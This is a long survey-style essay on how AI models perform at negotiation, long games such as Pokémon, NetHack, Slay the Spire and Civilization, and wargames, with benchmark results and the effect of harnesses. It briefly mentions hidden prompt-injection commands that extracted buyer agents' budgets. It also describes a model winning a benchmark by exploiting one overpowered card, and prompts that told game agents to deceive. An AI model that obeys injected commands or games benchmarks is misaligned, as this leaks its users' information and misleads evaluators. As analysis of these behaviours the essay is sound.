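In 2025, many buyer agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, despite instructions to avoid doing so. Sellers then used the budget as an anchor, a first number that pulls later offers toward it, and some buyers paid more than the list price. According to Zhu, Sun and colleagues, the DeepSeek models and the newest OpenAI models of the time did not overpay in this way. In the MIT competition, a hidden command could still extract such information, and it is unclear how well newer models resist these attacks while bargaining.

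The size of the first offer matters even when nobody reveals a limit. In *Project Deal*, Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest, whereas Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and got $35. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers of a house had a target price of $225,000 and a limit of $235,000, and most models opened at $225,000, which left them no room to concede and still reach the target. Going first does not help much by itself, however. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, buyers took 54% of the surplus when they went first and 53% when they went second.

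Conceding too early is still a problem for strong models. The buyers in Zhu and Sun's study won smaller discounts when they had larger budgets, because they tended to accept any price they could afford. In *TERMS-Bench*, all 13 models earned less when the counterpart's messages gave clues to its attitude than when the messages were neutral. Claude Opus 4.6, the best negotiator overall, lost 6.3 percentage points of surplus, and GPT-5.4 lost 0.9. Zhang and colleagues attribute the losses partly to models conceding too much to a friendly counterpart.

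They also gave Claude Opus 4.7 the correct probabilities for the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, but this closed only 1% of the gap between its performance and an ideal negotiator's. Giving it the actual values closed the whole gap. The model could use known facts but gained almost nothing from accurate probabilities, which resembles the disconnect between knowing and acting that Sobotka and colleagues found.

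The leading models now lose little by missing trades across issues. In Liang and Xu's main experiment, poor contract terms caused most of the lost surplus, but the total loss, excluding losses from delay, was under 5%. The newest models in these experiments, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the leading models of late 2026.

### Warmth or toughness?

Vaccaro and colleagues had GPT-4.5 rate how warm and how dominant each prompt in the MIT competition was. Warm agents reached more deals and did better on all the main measures. Dominant agents claimed more value when they reached a deal, but created less with the other side. These are correlations, and the warm prompts may also have been better in other ways.

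Either style can win in the sale with a surplus of 40. Suppose a tough agent takes 28 but reaches a deal only half the time, while a warm agent takes 20 and reaches a deal 80% of the time. The tough agent averages 14 and the warm agent 16. If the tough agent's deal rate rises to 60%, its average rises to 16.8, higher than the warm agent's. Toughness therefore works better when the other side can't easily walk away. Jared Curhan, one of the competition's organizers, similarly says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives.

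Other experiments offer less evidence that warmth helps. Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that, in contests between models, models with better reputations took slightly less of the surplus and models that lied more took slightly more. In *Project Deal*, instructions to bargain aggressively had no significant effect on sales or on prices, once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. However, those instructions were brief wishes stated in an interview, while the MIT contestants could test and refine their prompts.

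All the negotiations in the MIT competition were single encounters. Vaccaro and colleagues compare their result to the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which "nice" strategies did best. But Axelrod's players met the same opponent many times and could punish a betrayal, while warmth in the MIT competition had to help within one conversation. Repeated dealings would probably hurt the agent that used prompt injection, since its opponents disliked it so much and it would need the same partners again, as in Diplomacy. They could also hurt a warm agent that always gives way, because its partners would learn to wait for the next concession.

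## Long games played alone: Pokémon, NetHack, Minecraft and Slay the Spire

Finishing Pokémon Red takes far more decisions than a negotiation or a game of Diplomacy. A model that plays alone has to keep track of what it is doing and detect when it has gone wrong, but it doesn't have to outguess a rival. Games such as Civilization pose both difficulties because they are long and have rivals that also plan.

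### How errors add up

If a player chooses correctly 99% of the time and any wrong choice loses the game, the chance of getting through 100 choices is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 choices, it is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. To have a 50% chance of getting through 500, the player would need to choose correctly 99.86% of the time.

Real play is more forgiving because players can repair most mistakes. If the player fixes 95% of its wrong choices in time, only 0.05% of all choices are ruinous, and the chance of getting through 500 choices rises to 78%, but the chance of getting through 5,000 is still only 8%.

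Some of these games let a player recover from mistakes more easily than others. In NetHack and Slay the Spire, death ends the run, but a Pokémon player who loses a battle returns to an earlier safe place with less money and can try again as often as necessary. Mistakes in Pokémon therefore mostly waste time, and a model can make many of them and still finish the game.

The calculation also assumes that each mistake is independent of the last, but a false belief can cause the same mistake hundreds of times. If a model has wrongly noted that a cave's exit is to the north, it may walk north every time it reads the note, and a player moving at random would get out sooner.

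Models are prone to this because a long game produces far more text than fits in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once. Harnesses usually either replace the history with a summary, which is called compaction, or let the model keep notes in files. Both methods require judging early in the game what will matter later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, points out that each compaction can drop details such as why an earlier fix failed. In OpenAI's programming tool Codex, Astra can instead keep notes from one context window to the next and search the old windows for anything the notes left out.

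Late feedback is another problem. A card that a player adds to the deck early in Slay the Spire may lead to a loss against a boss much later, and by then the player has made hundreds of other choices that could also have caused the loss.

### Pokémon from 2025 to 2026

In Pokémon Red and Blue, the player explores a region, trains a team of creatures and wins eight badges before facing a final series of opponents, the Elite Four and the champion. These are the best-known runs by general-purpose models:

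| Model | Game and date | Result | Help from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red, from February 2025 | Three badges by April, unfinished after more than a month | Notes and navigation aids |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue, May 2025 | Finished after 813 hours | Map, coordinates, notes and helper models |
| GPT-5 | Red, August 2025 | Finished in 6,470 steps | Game data and notes |
| A later Claude model | Red, 2026 | Finished | Notes, with fewer aids than before |
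| Claude Fable 5 | FireRed, June 2026 | Finished | Screenshots only |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet played Pokémon Red on a public livestream, and Tom's Guide's *Claude AI has been continously playing Pokémon Red for over a month* reported that it still had not won. Engadget's *Claude isn't a great Pokémon player, and that's okay* describes two failures in which the button presses were easy but Claude was wrong about its progress. In one run, it reappeared at a Pokémon Center near Mt. Moon, a cave that players have to cross, and wrongly concluded that it had made it through. A more promising run ended in an endless loop because Claude did not realize that it had to talk to a character called Bill to continue the story.

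Gemini 2.5 Pro got further, but it had a different harness. According to BusinessGhana's *Gemini has beaten Pokémon Blue*, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google built the harness and ran the livestream. When Gemini earned its fifth badge, a Google product lead noted that the next best model had three, and acknowledged that the harnesses differed. The engineer kept changing the harness during the first run. Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 says that a second run, with a fixed harness, took 406.5 hours, half as long as the first. The model was much the same in both runs, so this supports the view that progress depends on the harness, although some of the time saved may have been due to luck.

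GPT-5 took 6,470 steps and o3 took 18,184 on the same livestream, according to its developer. A step there can include several button presses, so neither figure can be compared with Gemini's hours.

The later Claude runs are better evidence for the capability view, because the model got further with less help from the harness. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* lists some of the aids that had been removed by then. Earlier harnesses used a second copy of Claude to regularly criticize the first one's actions and keep it from getting stuck, and their prompts included more general advice and hints for understanding the screen. They also limited Claude's memory files and button presses to prevent mistakes. *On getting unstuck* credits gradual gains in memory, spatial reasoning and avoiding tunnel vision, and finds no single moment when Claude became able to win. It also attributes some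 of the improvement to tools, such as one for saving screenshots for later.

Claude Fable 5 went further and finished FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots, but it already knew a great deal about the game. *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased* examines the model's reasoning in a repeat of the run. 141 turns before the game gave it the relevant item, the model had noted which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. It also recognized a minor opponent and tried to recall his team, which was not shown on the screen.

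The lack of a map in the harness therefore matters less if the model has memorized the route. But memorization can't be the whole explanation. The game is nearly 30 years old and its walkthroughs are all over the internet, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet had presumably learned much of the same material, and it still got stuck. The ability to connect memorized facts to the current situation seems to have improved.

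An agent that can finish the game may still not play it well. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (2025) describes a competition with more than 100 teams, whose agents either fought battles or tried to finish a Pokémon game as quickly as possible. It reports considerable gaps in performance between language models, specialized systems trained by trial and error, and elite human players.

### NetHack, where death is permanent

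In NetHack, the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon to fetch an amulet, climbs back out with it, and then crosses several other dangerous levels to offer it at an altar. A winning game can take hundreds of thousands of steps. The dungeon is different in each game, so players can't rely on a memorized route, but knowing how the monsters and items work helps a lot.

*Playing NetHack with LLMs* (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024) presented NetPlay, the first language-model agent to play NetHack without training on it. The team chose the game partly because researchers had mostly tested such agents on Minecraft, where the team considered long-term planning relatively straightforward. Later in 2024, the benchmark BALROG measured how far models got in six games, including NetHack. The best model at NetHack, OpenAI's o1-preview, got about 1.5% of the way to a win on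 average.

GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. To have an even chance of surviving that many turns, a player's risk of making a fatal mistake could be no higher than about 1 in 54,000 per turn.

Kenny had spent months building harnesses by hand, and in January thought that a model would need a carefully designed one to win. Astra wrote its own, and Kenny did not read the code. The harness turned the terminal screen into a more structured description, let Astra send several actions at once without blindly repeating them, handled tedious tasks with ordinary programs, and stored notes in files instead of one very long conversation. It probably mattered a great deal, but the fact that Astra wrote it complicates the harness view.

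Astra came close on its first attempt and won on its third. Three attempts are too few to show how often it would win, and it played a dwarven Valkyrie, one of the easier characters. It could also consult the game's source code. Human enthusiasts do this too, and *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) calls it practically a rite of passage.

By 2020, two specialized bots had already won an older version of NetHack. One of them did so by predicting the random numbers behind the game's events, a trick the developers soon blocked. Ryan and colleagues work at Antithesis, a company that tests software by exploring the states the software can reach. Their system finds a winning path within five minutes on nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, the numbers that determine a game's random events. When it succeeds, it typically takes less than two minutes.

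That is far more reliable than Astra, but the task is easier in that a system searching for a winning path can abandon any path on which the character dies, while Astra had one life per game. Antithesis's result shows how much search adds when a program can explore the same game repeatedly. AI agents also helped direct its search, so this isn't simply a comparison between language models and search programs.

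### Minecraft and the cost of one explosion

Minecraft players mostly set their own goals, such as finding iron, making armor or building a house. In 2023 the agent Voyager used GPT-4 to write short programs for such tasks. It saved the programs that worked in a library and combined them later, so it did not have to work out how to make a pickaxe each time. A saved program is a more reliable memory than a note because the agent can run it without interpreting it.

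In September 2026, the company Vals AI ran GPT-6 Astra in Minecraft for 141 hours. The Tom's Hardware article *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any earlier AI system. It then put all its valuable late-game items in one chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes, destroyed the chest and Astra's bed, which marks where a player returns after dying. Astra found out only later that it had lost the items, and spent several hours growing potatoes.

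Tom's Hardware describes this as a human-like loss of motivation, but a simpler description is that Astra failed to make a new plan. It still had its world and the knowledge to remake the items, so the loss was serious but recoverable. Storing everything in one chest was also a planning error, which ordinary progress would not have revealed because the chest was safe until the creeper arrived. This is one run, and Astra might have responded differently to an explosion at another time.

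Real-time games, unlike turn-based ones, keep running while a model thinks, and a model may need minutes to think about something a person does in seconds. Notebookcheck reports that when a hobbyist had Astra play the three-dimensional puzzle game Portal, the harness froze the game whenever the model was thinking. Astra played the full game without a walkthrough or scripted help. Freezing the game lets researchers test planning separately from speed, but a person playing Portal normally does not get that help.

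### Slay the Spire

In Slay the Spire, a player fights a series of monsters with a deck of cards. Each turn, the player draws a few cards and has limited energy to play them. Between fights, the player chooses a path on a branching map and picks new cards. A player who dies starts again with a basic deck. A deck's strength depends on how its cards work together, so a good card choice in one run can be a bad one in the next.

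On October 14, 2026, Epoch AI released SpireClimb, a benchmark based on Slay the Spire and its 2026 sequel. Models have to read the screen, click on the right things and play for long stretches without help. Chen (2026) reports in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* that leading models could barely beat the game a few months earlier and now win more than 90% of runs at the easiest setting. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at that setting. At the hardest setting, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none.

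Small differences in reliability could explain much of this drop. A run has roughly 50 rooms. If every room were equally dangerous, a player with a 96.5% chance of surviving each one would win 17% of runs, while a player with a 99.7% chance would win 85%, about the rate of the best human players. Astra's 98% win rate at the easiest setting corresponds to a 99.96% chance of surviving each room.

However, current models playing at the hardest setting struggle mainly in the second half and die because they put safety first, according to Fujiwara (2026), *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, a Japanese news report on a study of these models. A player who avoids risky fights also misses their rewards, and may reach the last bosses with a deck too weak to beat them. If that is what happens, the models are giving too much weight to the next fight and too little to the ones after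 it, which is a failure of long-range planning.

Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, so models' training data includes a lot of writing about it. The sequel came out in March 2026, and Astra won 35% of runs at its hardest setting. This shows that the model can play well without years of published advice about the particular cards, which counts against a simple version of the pattern view. Astra's win rate was higher than in the original, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so this doesn't mean that Astra plays the sequel better.

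Specialized systems play both games much better. *Amber Eye* (8e9f) describes a program that began with almost no knowledge of the original game and played 13.8 million games over about a month on a desktop computer. It considers up to 262,000 positions per move. *『Slay the Spire 2』のアセンション10に“80％勝てるAI”* (Kaneko, 2026), an interview on the Japanese site AUTOMATON, introduces AlphaDefect, a research system for the sequel.

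| Player | Original, hardest setting | Sequel, hardest setting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 20% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | 17% | 35% |
| Top human players (estimates) | 85% | 95% |
| Amber Eye | 90% | Does not play it |
| AlphaDefect | Does not play it | About 80% |

Amber Eye's 90% comes from 100 games with a single character, so it doesn't prove that the program is better than the best human players. Its lead over the general-purpose models is too large to be luck and fits the search view well. Amber Eye needed a fast simulator of the game and more practice than a person could get in several lifetimes, while Astra started with neither.

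### Learning from practice in Earthborne Rangers

Epoch AI tests whether a model gets better at a long game with repeated play, using Earthborne Rangers, a little-known board game about exploring a wilderness. The model plays the opening segment ten times and may take notes. The segment takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model's score is the better of its last two playthroughs, out of a possible 21 objectives.

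Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement even over 30 playthroughs. Their main tactical weakness was taking too much fatigue, the game's version of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so fatigue reduces the player's time and resources as well as health. An expert takes about 0.6 points per round and gets about 15 rounds a day, while a random player takes 3.5 points and gets about 5 rounds. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.1 points and got fewer than 8 rounds, because they often pursued objectives without first dealing with the threats around them.

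The models also experimented too little. They kept returning to the same few decks, even though the best deck might score twice as much as the worst and most of the playthroughs were free practice. A strategy guide by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, so even good notes would not have solved the problem. A later, more explicit guide helped more.

This changed within three months. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* now reports that leading models score above the median person on average and occasionally match the best. Thirteen people completed the test under similar conditions, taking up to 60 hours each, and the best scored all 21 objectives. They varied in experience and came from the researchers' own networks, so the median is based on a small and rather unusual group.

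GPT-6 Astra at first did even better, achieving a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's page on Benjamin Ou, one of the benchmark's researchers. The card let Astra skip much of the work of managing fatigue and travel. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wanted to measure learning in general, not whether a model can find a single trick. The top human player had also used the card, and earlier models had played it without discovering what it could do. Finding that use was arguably the kind of exploration the July models lacked, so although the ban makes the benchmark more informative about the rest of the game, it leaves out some of Astra's achievement.

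Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after ten playthroughs with its score when it gets only two. At the time of an outside audit in July, this difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from the extra practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. The auditors had found that agents left contradictions in their notes and recorded irrelevant anecdotes instead of long-term strategy. They suggested making the agents reorganize their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it considers keeping good notes part of the skill it is testing.

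The harness still affects the scores. When compaction took place at 250,000 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of near the limit of the context window, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher and Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Using the same setting for every model would therefore have favored one of these two, and the difference amounts to two or three objectives.

### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

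ARC-AGI-3 gives the clearest measurement of a harness's effect. It has 135 small turn-based games, according to the news site EconoTimes (2026). Players get no instructions and have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The games are new, so a model can't recall a walkthrough. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, compares the number of actions a model needs with the median for people who completed the same level. It tested about 500 members of the public.

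ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores with two harnesses. A model usually reasons privately before each action. With the standard harness, the only reasoning it keeps for the next request is what it chooses to write down in notes. The other harness, the provider adapter, uses OpenAI's own system to preserve the private reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and to compact long conversations.

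| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two famous scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the adapter added 45 points at high effort and 36 at maximum effort. Astra did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness at maximum effort. The adapter also reduced the cost of the full test at high effort from $40,705 to $18,817. In games Astra solved both ways, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, probably because the model kept having to work out again what it had already understood when it used the standard harness.

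In its announcement, OpenAI reports only the 99.9% score and says Astra "saturates" the test. In a footnote, the company says its harness changes two settings to better match real-world performance, and that neither change specifically targets ARC-AGI-3. By this reasoning, the score from the standard harness understates what Astra can do, because that harness removes a memory the model has whenever customers use it.

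ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare all models through the same minimal interface, and believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the test that way. It uses the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the tools its provider designed for it. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on. It calls Astra's results a major milestone but not proof of general intelligence, partly because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

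Which score to use depends on the claim. OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and the footnote about the harness mentions only Astra. If the other two models used the standard harness, the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, which is still more than twice the score of Claude Opus 5. For a comparison with people, the adapter seems fairer, since the human players could also remember their thoughts from earlier moves. At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

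The result supports the harness view's warning about scores, but not the stronger claim that the harness was responsible for the play. The adapter only lets the model keep what it has worked out. It contains no maps, rules or advice about the games, whereas some of the prompts that improved play in Diplomacy included instructions to attack. The standard harness still measures something useful, because no harness can keep everything in a game as long as NetHack, so a model will always depend to some extent on what it chooses to save. Astra recorded the positions of objects and the order of planned moves in a compact code of its own, but the standard scores show that these notes were often not enough.

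ARC Prize also ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, where it could write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and another to predict the guards' patrols, and checked the predictions against the screen. In other games it wrote its own search algorithms. ARC Prize treats such results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, because the human players could not run code. The results make it hard to separate general-purpose models strictly from search programs, since here a general-purpose model wrote the search program while learning the game.

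## Long strategy simulations: Civilization and conquest games

A Civilization player who makes no serious mistake can still lose because a rival wins first, whereas a similarly careful NetHack player will usually survive. Each Civilization player builds an empire over several hundred turns, and Civilization VI has six routes to victory: science, culture, conquest, religion, diplomacy and, if time runs out, the highest score. Several of these routes don't involve attacking anyone, so a player has to keep checking every rival's progress on each one.

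### The destruction of Toulouse

*I Gave an AI a Civilization to Run. It Built a Nuke* (2026), by Liam Wilkinson of the Tony Blair Institute, describes a Civilization game lost by an agent running on Claude. By the middle of the game, the agent dominated trade, had alliances on every border and was close to a diplomatic victory. But a player can also win by culture, by attracting enough foreign tourists, and French culture had been spreading to every city on the map for about a hundred turns. When the agent finally noticed, it had no peaceful way to stop France. On turn 305 it destroyed the French city of Toulouse with two nuclear devices. France still won, through a different type of victory from the one the agent was trying to block.

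The agent had carried out its own plan well, and its failure was in watching for threats to that plan. The two skills are easy to confuse, because a player who falls behind and a player who overlooks a rival both end up losing. (Whether models are too quick to use nuclear weapons is a separate question, which crisis simulations address more directly.)

A person playing on a screen sees the map, notifications and moving units all at once, but the harness showed the agent only what it requested through one of 76 tools. The basic overview was only four lines on the agent's own score, income, research and cities. Wilkinson calls the resulting blindness the "sensorium effect". In another game, the agent played India and built a dominant lead in science while France spread Catholicism across the map for 76 turns. The agent had tools for tracking religion and instructions to use them.

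### Three wins in 23 games

*CivBench* (Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) turned this harness into a benchmark and ran 23 full games against Civilization VI's built-in computer players. Each game took two to eight hours and cost between $31 and $229. The models date from early 2026.

| Model | Games | Wins | Losses with no check in the last 20 turns | Commitments carried out within 10 turns |
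|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 3 of 6 | 48.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 1 | 1 of 5 | 65.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 8 | 0 | 4 of 8 | 63.2% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 of 1 | Not reported |

All three wins were science victories in the easier of two scenarios, which was used in 19 of the games. An average player would lose most games against several rivals, so this record doesn't prove that the models play worse than the built-in players. It is also far too small to rank the models.

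The evidence about monitoring is stronger. Every model received a playbook with a warning that the model would receive only the information it requested and an instruction to check all six kinds of victory every 20 turns. The models checked only every 30 to 75 turns. In all 20 losses, a check would have revealed the threat at least 20 turns before the end, but in eight of them the agent made no check in the last 20 turns.

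The agents also didn't become more alert as the danger grew. They made a check within the last 20 turns in 12 of the 20 losses (60%), which is no more than routine checking would produce. An agent that checks every 30 turns, regardless of what is happening in the game, would make a check within the last 20 turns about 67% of the time, and one that checks every 75 turns would do so about 27% of the time. Andrews and colleagues also found that monitoring of all kinds made up only 1% to 2% of the agents' requests and did not increase toward the end.

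More checking might not have prevented these losses, since the agents did check in 12 of the games and still lost. A harness could also show every rival's progress automatically, which might fix much of the problem if the harness is the cause. The researchers suggest this but have not tested it.

The researchers took 142 concrete commitments from the agents' diaries, such as founding a second city, and checked whether the agents carried them out within ten turns. A commitment scored one if the agent fulfilled it and a half if it did so partly. The average was 57.7%, rising to only 63.4% after 20 turns. The agents may have had good reasons to abandon some plans. Claude Opus 4.6 scored lowest on follow-through but won the most games, though with so few games this may be due to chance.

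### Dividing up the work

Researchers have long simplified Civilization for AI players. *Terra Nova* (2025) describes a 2010 program that chose among four preset styles of play in Civilization IV, and a 2011 program that combined search with advice from the Civilization II manual. *CivRealm* (2024) gave agents all of Freeciv, an open-source relative of Civilization. Language models were expected to benefit from their knowledge of history, war and politics, but both they and agents trained by trial and error struggled to get far.

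In *SAGA*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this to asking a model to plan everything at once. An approaching army then draws attention away from granaries and marketplaces, which take longer to bring benefits but support everything else. All five language-model agents they used for comparison built too many soldiers and neglected their cities. The models also had trouble using map coordinates to work out which enemy was near which city.

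SAGA uses ordinary code to turn the coordinates into short sentences about distance, direction and danger. A planner then writes separate instructions for six controllers, for areas such as cities, research and the army, so an emergency can change the military plan without disturbing the rest. SAGA had the highest average score of the six agents and was significantly ahead of all the others in city development. The researchers did not retrain the model and rebuilt the other agents on the same infrastructure, so the gain seems to come from the harness, which includes strategic advice that experts wrote into the prompts.

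SAGA's code also does some of the monitoring, forcing a new plan when enemy soldiers come within four tiles of a city, when a city falls, or when the agent meets a new opponent. Triggers like these would not have caught the spread of French culture, because someone has to anticipate each threat.

*Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a hybrid system for Civilization V, divides the work more drastically and leaves the model only the strategy. The model chooses which victory to pursue, what to research and which policies to adopt, and it sets 34 numerical priorities, such as how much to value expansion or gold. The game's own code moves the units and runs the cities.

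The same team used this hybrid for a second benchmark, also called *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). They ran 307 eight-player games with seven models. Since each game has only one winner, they trained a network to estimate on each turn every player's chance of winning, and based Elo ratings on those estimates. In some setups, a weaker model summarized the game in briefings for the main model.

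| Who sets the strategy | Rating |
|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5, with briefings | 1503 |
| The built-in computer player | 1500 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1497 |
| Qwen-3.5, with briefings | 1496 |
| MiniMax-M2.5, with briefings | 1491 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 1436 |
| Qwen-3.5 | 1421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with briefings | 1398 |
| Fixed priorities, random research and policies | 1339 |

None of the setups consistently beat the built-in player, though the best four were statistically indistinguishable from it. Matching it is still an achievement, because experts have refined its rules for more than a decade and the models got little guidance. But strategy can make only a limited difference in this test. The built-in player is rated only 161 points above the version with almost no strategy, so it would do better about 72% of the time. The tactical code that all the players share probably explains much of their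 performance.

Briefings raised Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen-3.5 by about 70 points each and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 99. This is another case where the same harness change helps some models and hurts others.

Unlike the agents in Civilization VI, these models automatically received a report on everyone's progress toward victory each turn, but they still reacted late. Most changed their target only two to six times a game, compared with about 20 times for the built-in player, and usually when their estimated chance of winning was already well below the one in eight that an even contest would give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 65% to 78% of its time pursuing science. When two copies played in the same game, both usually pursued science, and each made the other less likely to win. Showing a model what its rivals are doing may therefore not be enough to make it respond in time, although Chen and colleagues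 point out that staying with a plan can also be a strength.

Neither CivBench has a human baseline. Chen and colleagues designed theirs so that people could join, but leave that for later work.

### When refusing peace makes sense

*Age of LLM* (Ricci, 2026) tested whether models would settle a war by agreement. Two models start on opposite sides of a small map, mine credits and uranium, and try to destroy each other's base. A player can win with tanks or with a nuclear launch, which requires 25 uranium, a finished silo and the enemy base's location. Neither side can see the other's uranium. Fifteen models played 54 matches, 46 of which ended with a nuclear launch.

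The models sent 1,804 messages but rarely reached agreement. They accepted one of 14 peace proposals, three of 46 proposed ceasefires and three of 59 ultimatums to surrender.

Ricci argues that refusing peace was often rational. A win is worth three points, a peace one point to each side, and a loss nothing. A player who wins with probability p can expect 3p points from fighting on, and so should refuse peace whenever p is above one third. In an even match, both sides should refuse. If every game fought to the end has a winner, the two players' chances add up to one, so at least one is above one third and that player should fight on. The low acceptance rate therefore reflects the scoring more than the models' attitude to peace.

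A ceasefire bans ordinary attacks for three turns, but either player can still launch a nuclear weapon by using six extra uranium. Accepting a ceasefire gives the opponent time to finish a bomb without being attacked by tanks, but it gives the accepting player the same time, so whoever is ahead in collecting uranium should welcome it. Three acceptances in 46 could reflect sound caution or a habit of refusing.

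In the one match that ended in peace, DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 uranium and a working silo, while GLM 5.2 had 11. DeepSeek said it had 25 and demanded a draw, and GLM accepted. Ricci treats this as successful deterrence. GLM did well to get a point, but DeepSeek needed only one more uranium and probably gave up a win.

Players could also surrender to an ultimatum for half a point, which is worth doing if their chance of winning is below one sixth. Many losers would have scored higher by surrendering, but they couldn't see how close their opponent was to launching. The models had trouble tracking hidden facts in general. About 58% of the 295 illegal actions involved places the model couldn't see, units it didn't have or targets that weren't there.

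The rules changed several times during the project, and each model played only 3 to 15 matches. The prompt also contained two pieces of tactical advice, which may have encouraged scouting and tank building.

### Winning territory by negotiation

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players compete for 12 territories, ten of which form four regions. Each player has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions in opposite corners of the map, and the first to do so wins. Players see only their own territories and the neighboring ones.

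On each turn, a player places new troops and can then attack, start one private conversation, or send troops to strengthen another player. Nothing enforces agreements. In one game, Yellow hid a conflicting objective from Blue, allied with both Blue and Green, and persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, used Blue's support, and won on turn 17 by betraying Blue.

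Forty people from the University of California, Berkeley, played 82 games, each against three models, and won 41.5% of them, compared with an equal share of 25%. Six models playing from the same starting positions won an average of 22.0%, and the strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, won 44.6%. This suggests that Gemini 3.1 Pro was about as good as these people, but they were not expert players, and with so few games a gap of ten percentage points could be missed. Weak opponents such as GPT-4.1 Mini also made it easier for both the people and Gemini to win.

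People bargained harder than the models. They accepted 56.3% of deals without a counteroffer, compared with 79.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They promised to send troops in about one deal in 16, while the average model did so in more than one in three. People kept 65.4% of their agreements, compared with 77.7% for Gemini and 70.2% for the average model. O'Neill and colleagues describe people as much less reliable partners, which is true in comparison with Gemini, but the average model's rate is not significantly different from the human one.

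The researchers then changed how one agent negotiated, and had it play from 162 starting positions:

| Change | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Bargain more aggressively | 30.9% |
| Ask for more support | 30.9% |
| Deceive when useful | 32.7% |

In O'Neill and colleagues' game, losing the ability to negotiate nearly halved the win rate. In Diplomacy, by contrast, Wongkamjan and colleagues found that messages barely affected Cicero's results. O'Neill and colleagues kept their map simple so that talking would matter more than calculation.

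A few sentences in the prompt raised the win rate by about ten percentage points, which supports the harness view. But the evidence for each prompt is only moderately strong, and all of the agent's opponents were models. Hard bargaining and deception may work less well on people, who accept fewer offers without changes and give away fewer troops.

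## Judgment in wargames and crisis simulations

In O'Neill and colleagues' map game, the first player to control two regions won, so the win rate was a fair measure of skill. A crisis between nuclear powers has no agreed winning condition. If a leader gives up a border province to avoid a war, two experts who know every detail of the case can still disagree about whether that was good judgment.

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which players act as leaders or commanders and their decisions affect the rest of the game. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, distinguish games that train people from games that try to answer a question, for example how a crisis over Taiwan might develop. They argue that much of the value of the second kind lies in how players reach their decisions, such as which intelligence they ignore or whether working in a team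 makes them more aggressive. Organizers therefore interview players afterwards. Games are especially important in nuclear strategy because there has never been a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

### Judging a player without a score

Researchers can compare a player's decisions with those of experts, with history, or with written criteria. History is little help with nuclear war, and language models have been trained on accounts of it. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe Napoleonic wargames in which a model playing France always invaded Russia in 1812, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game. Such a model would match the historical record well but still be a bad strategist. League and Dawson link this to earlier research in which models did worse under unfamiliar conditions because they relied more on recall than on reasoning.

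The US Army War College grades one of its exams against written criteria, and a benchmark for language models is based on that exam. Faculty question each student and grade strategic thinking, use of the course's concepts, and communication. A student needs at least a B in all three.

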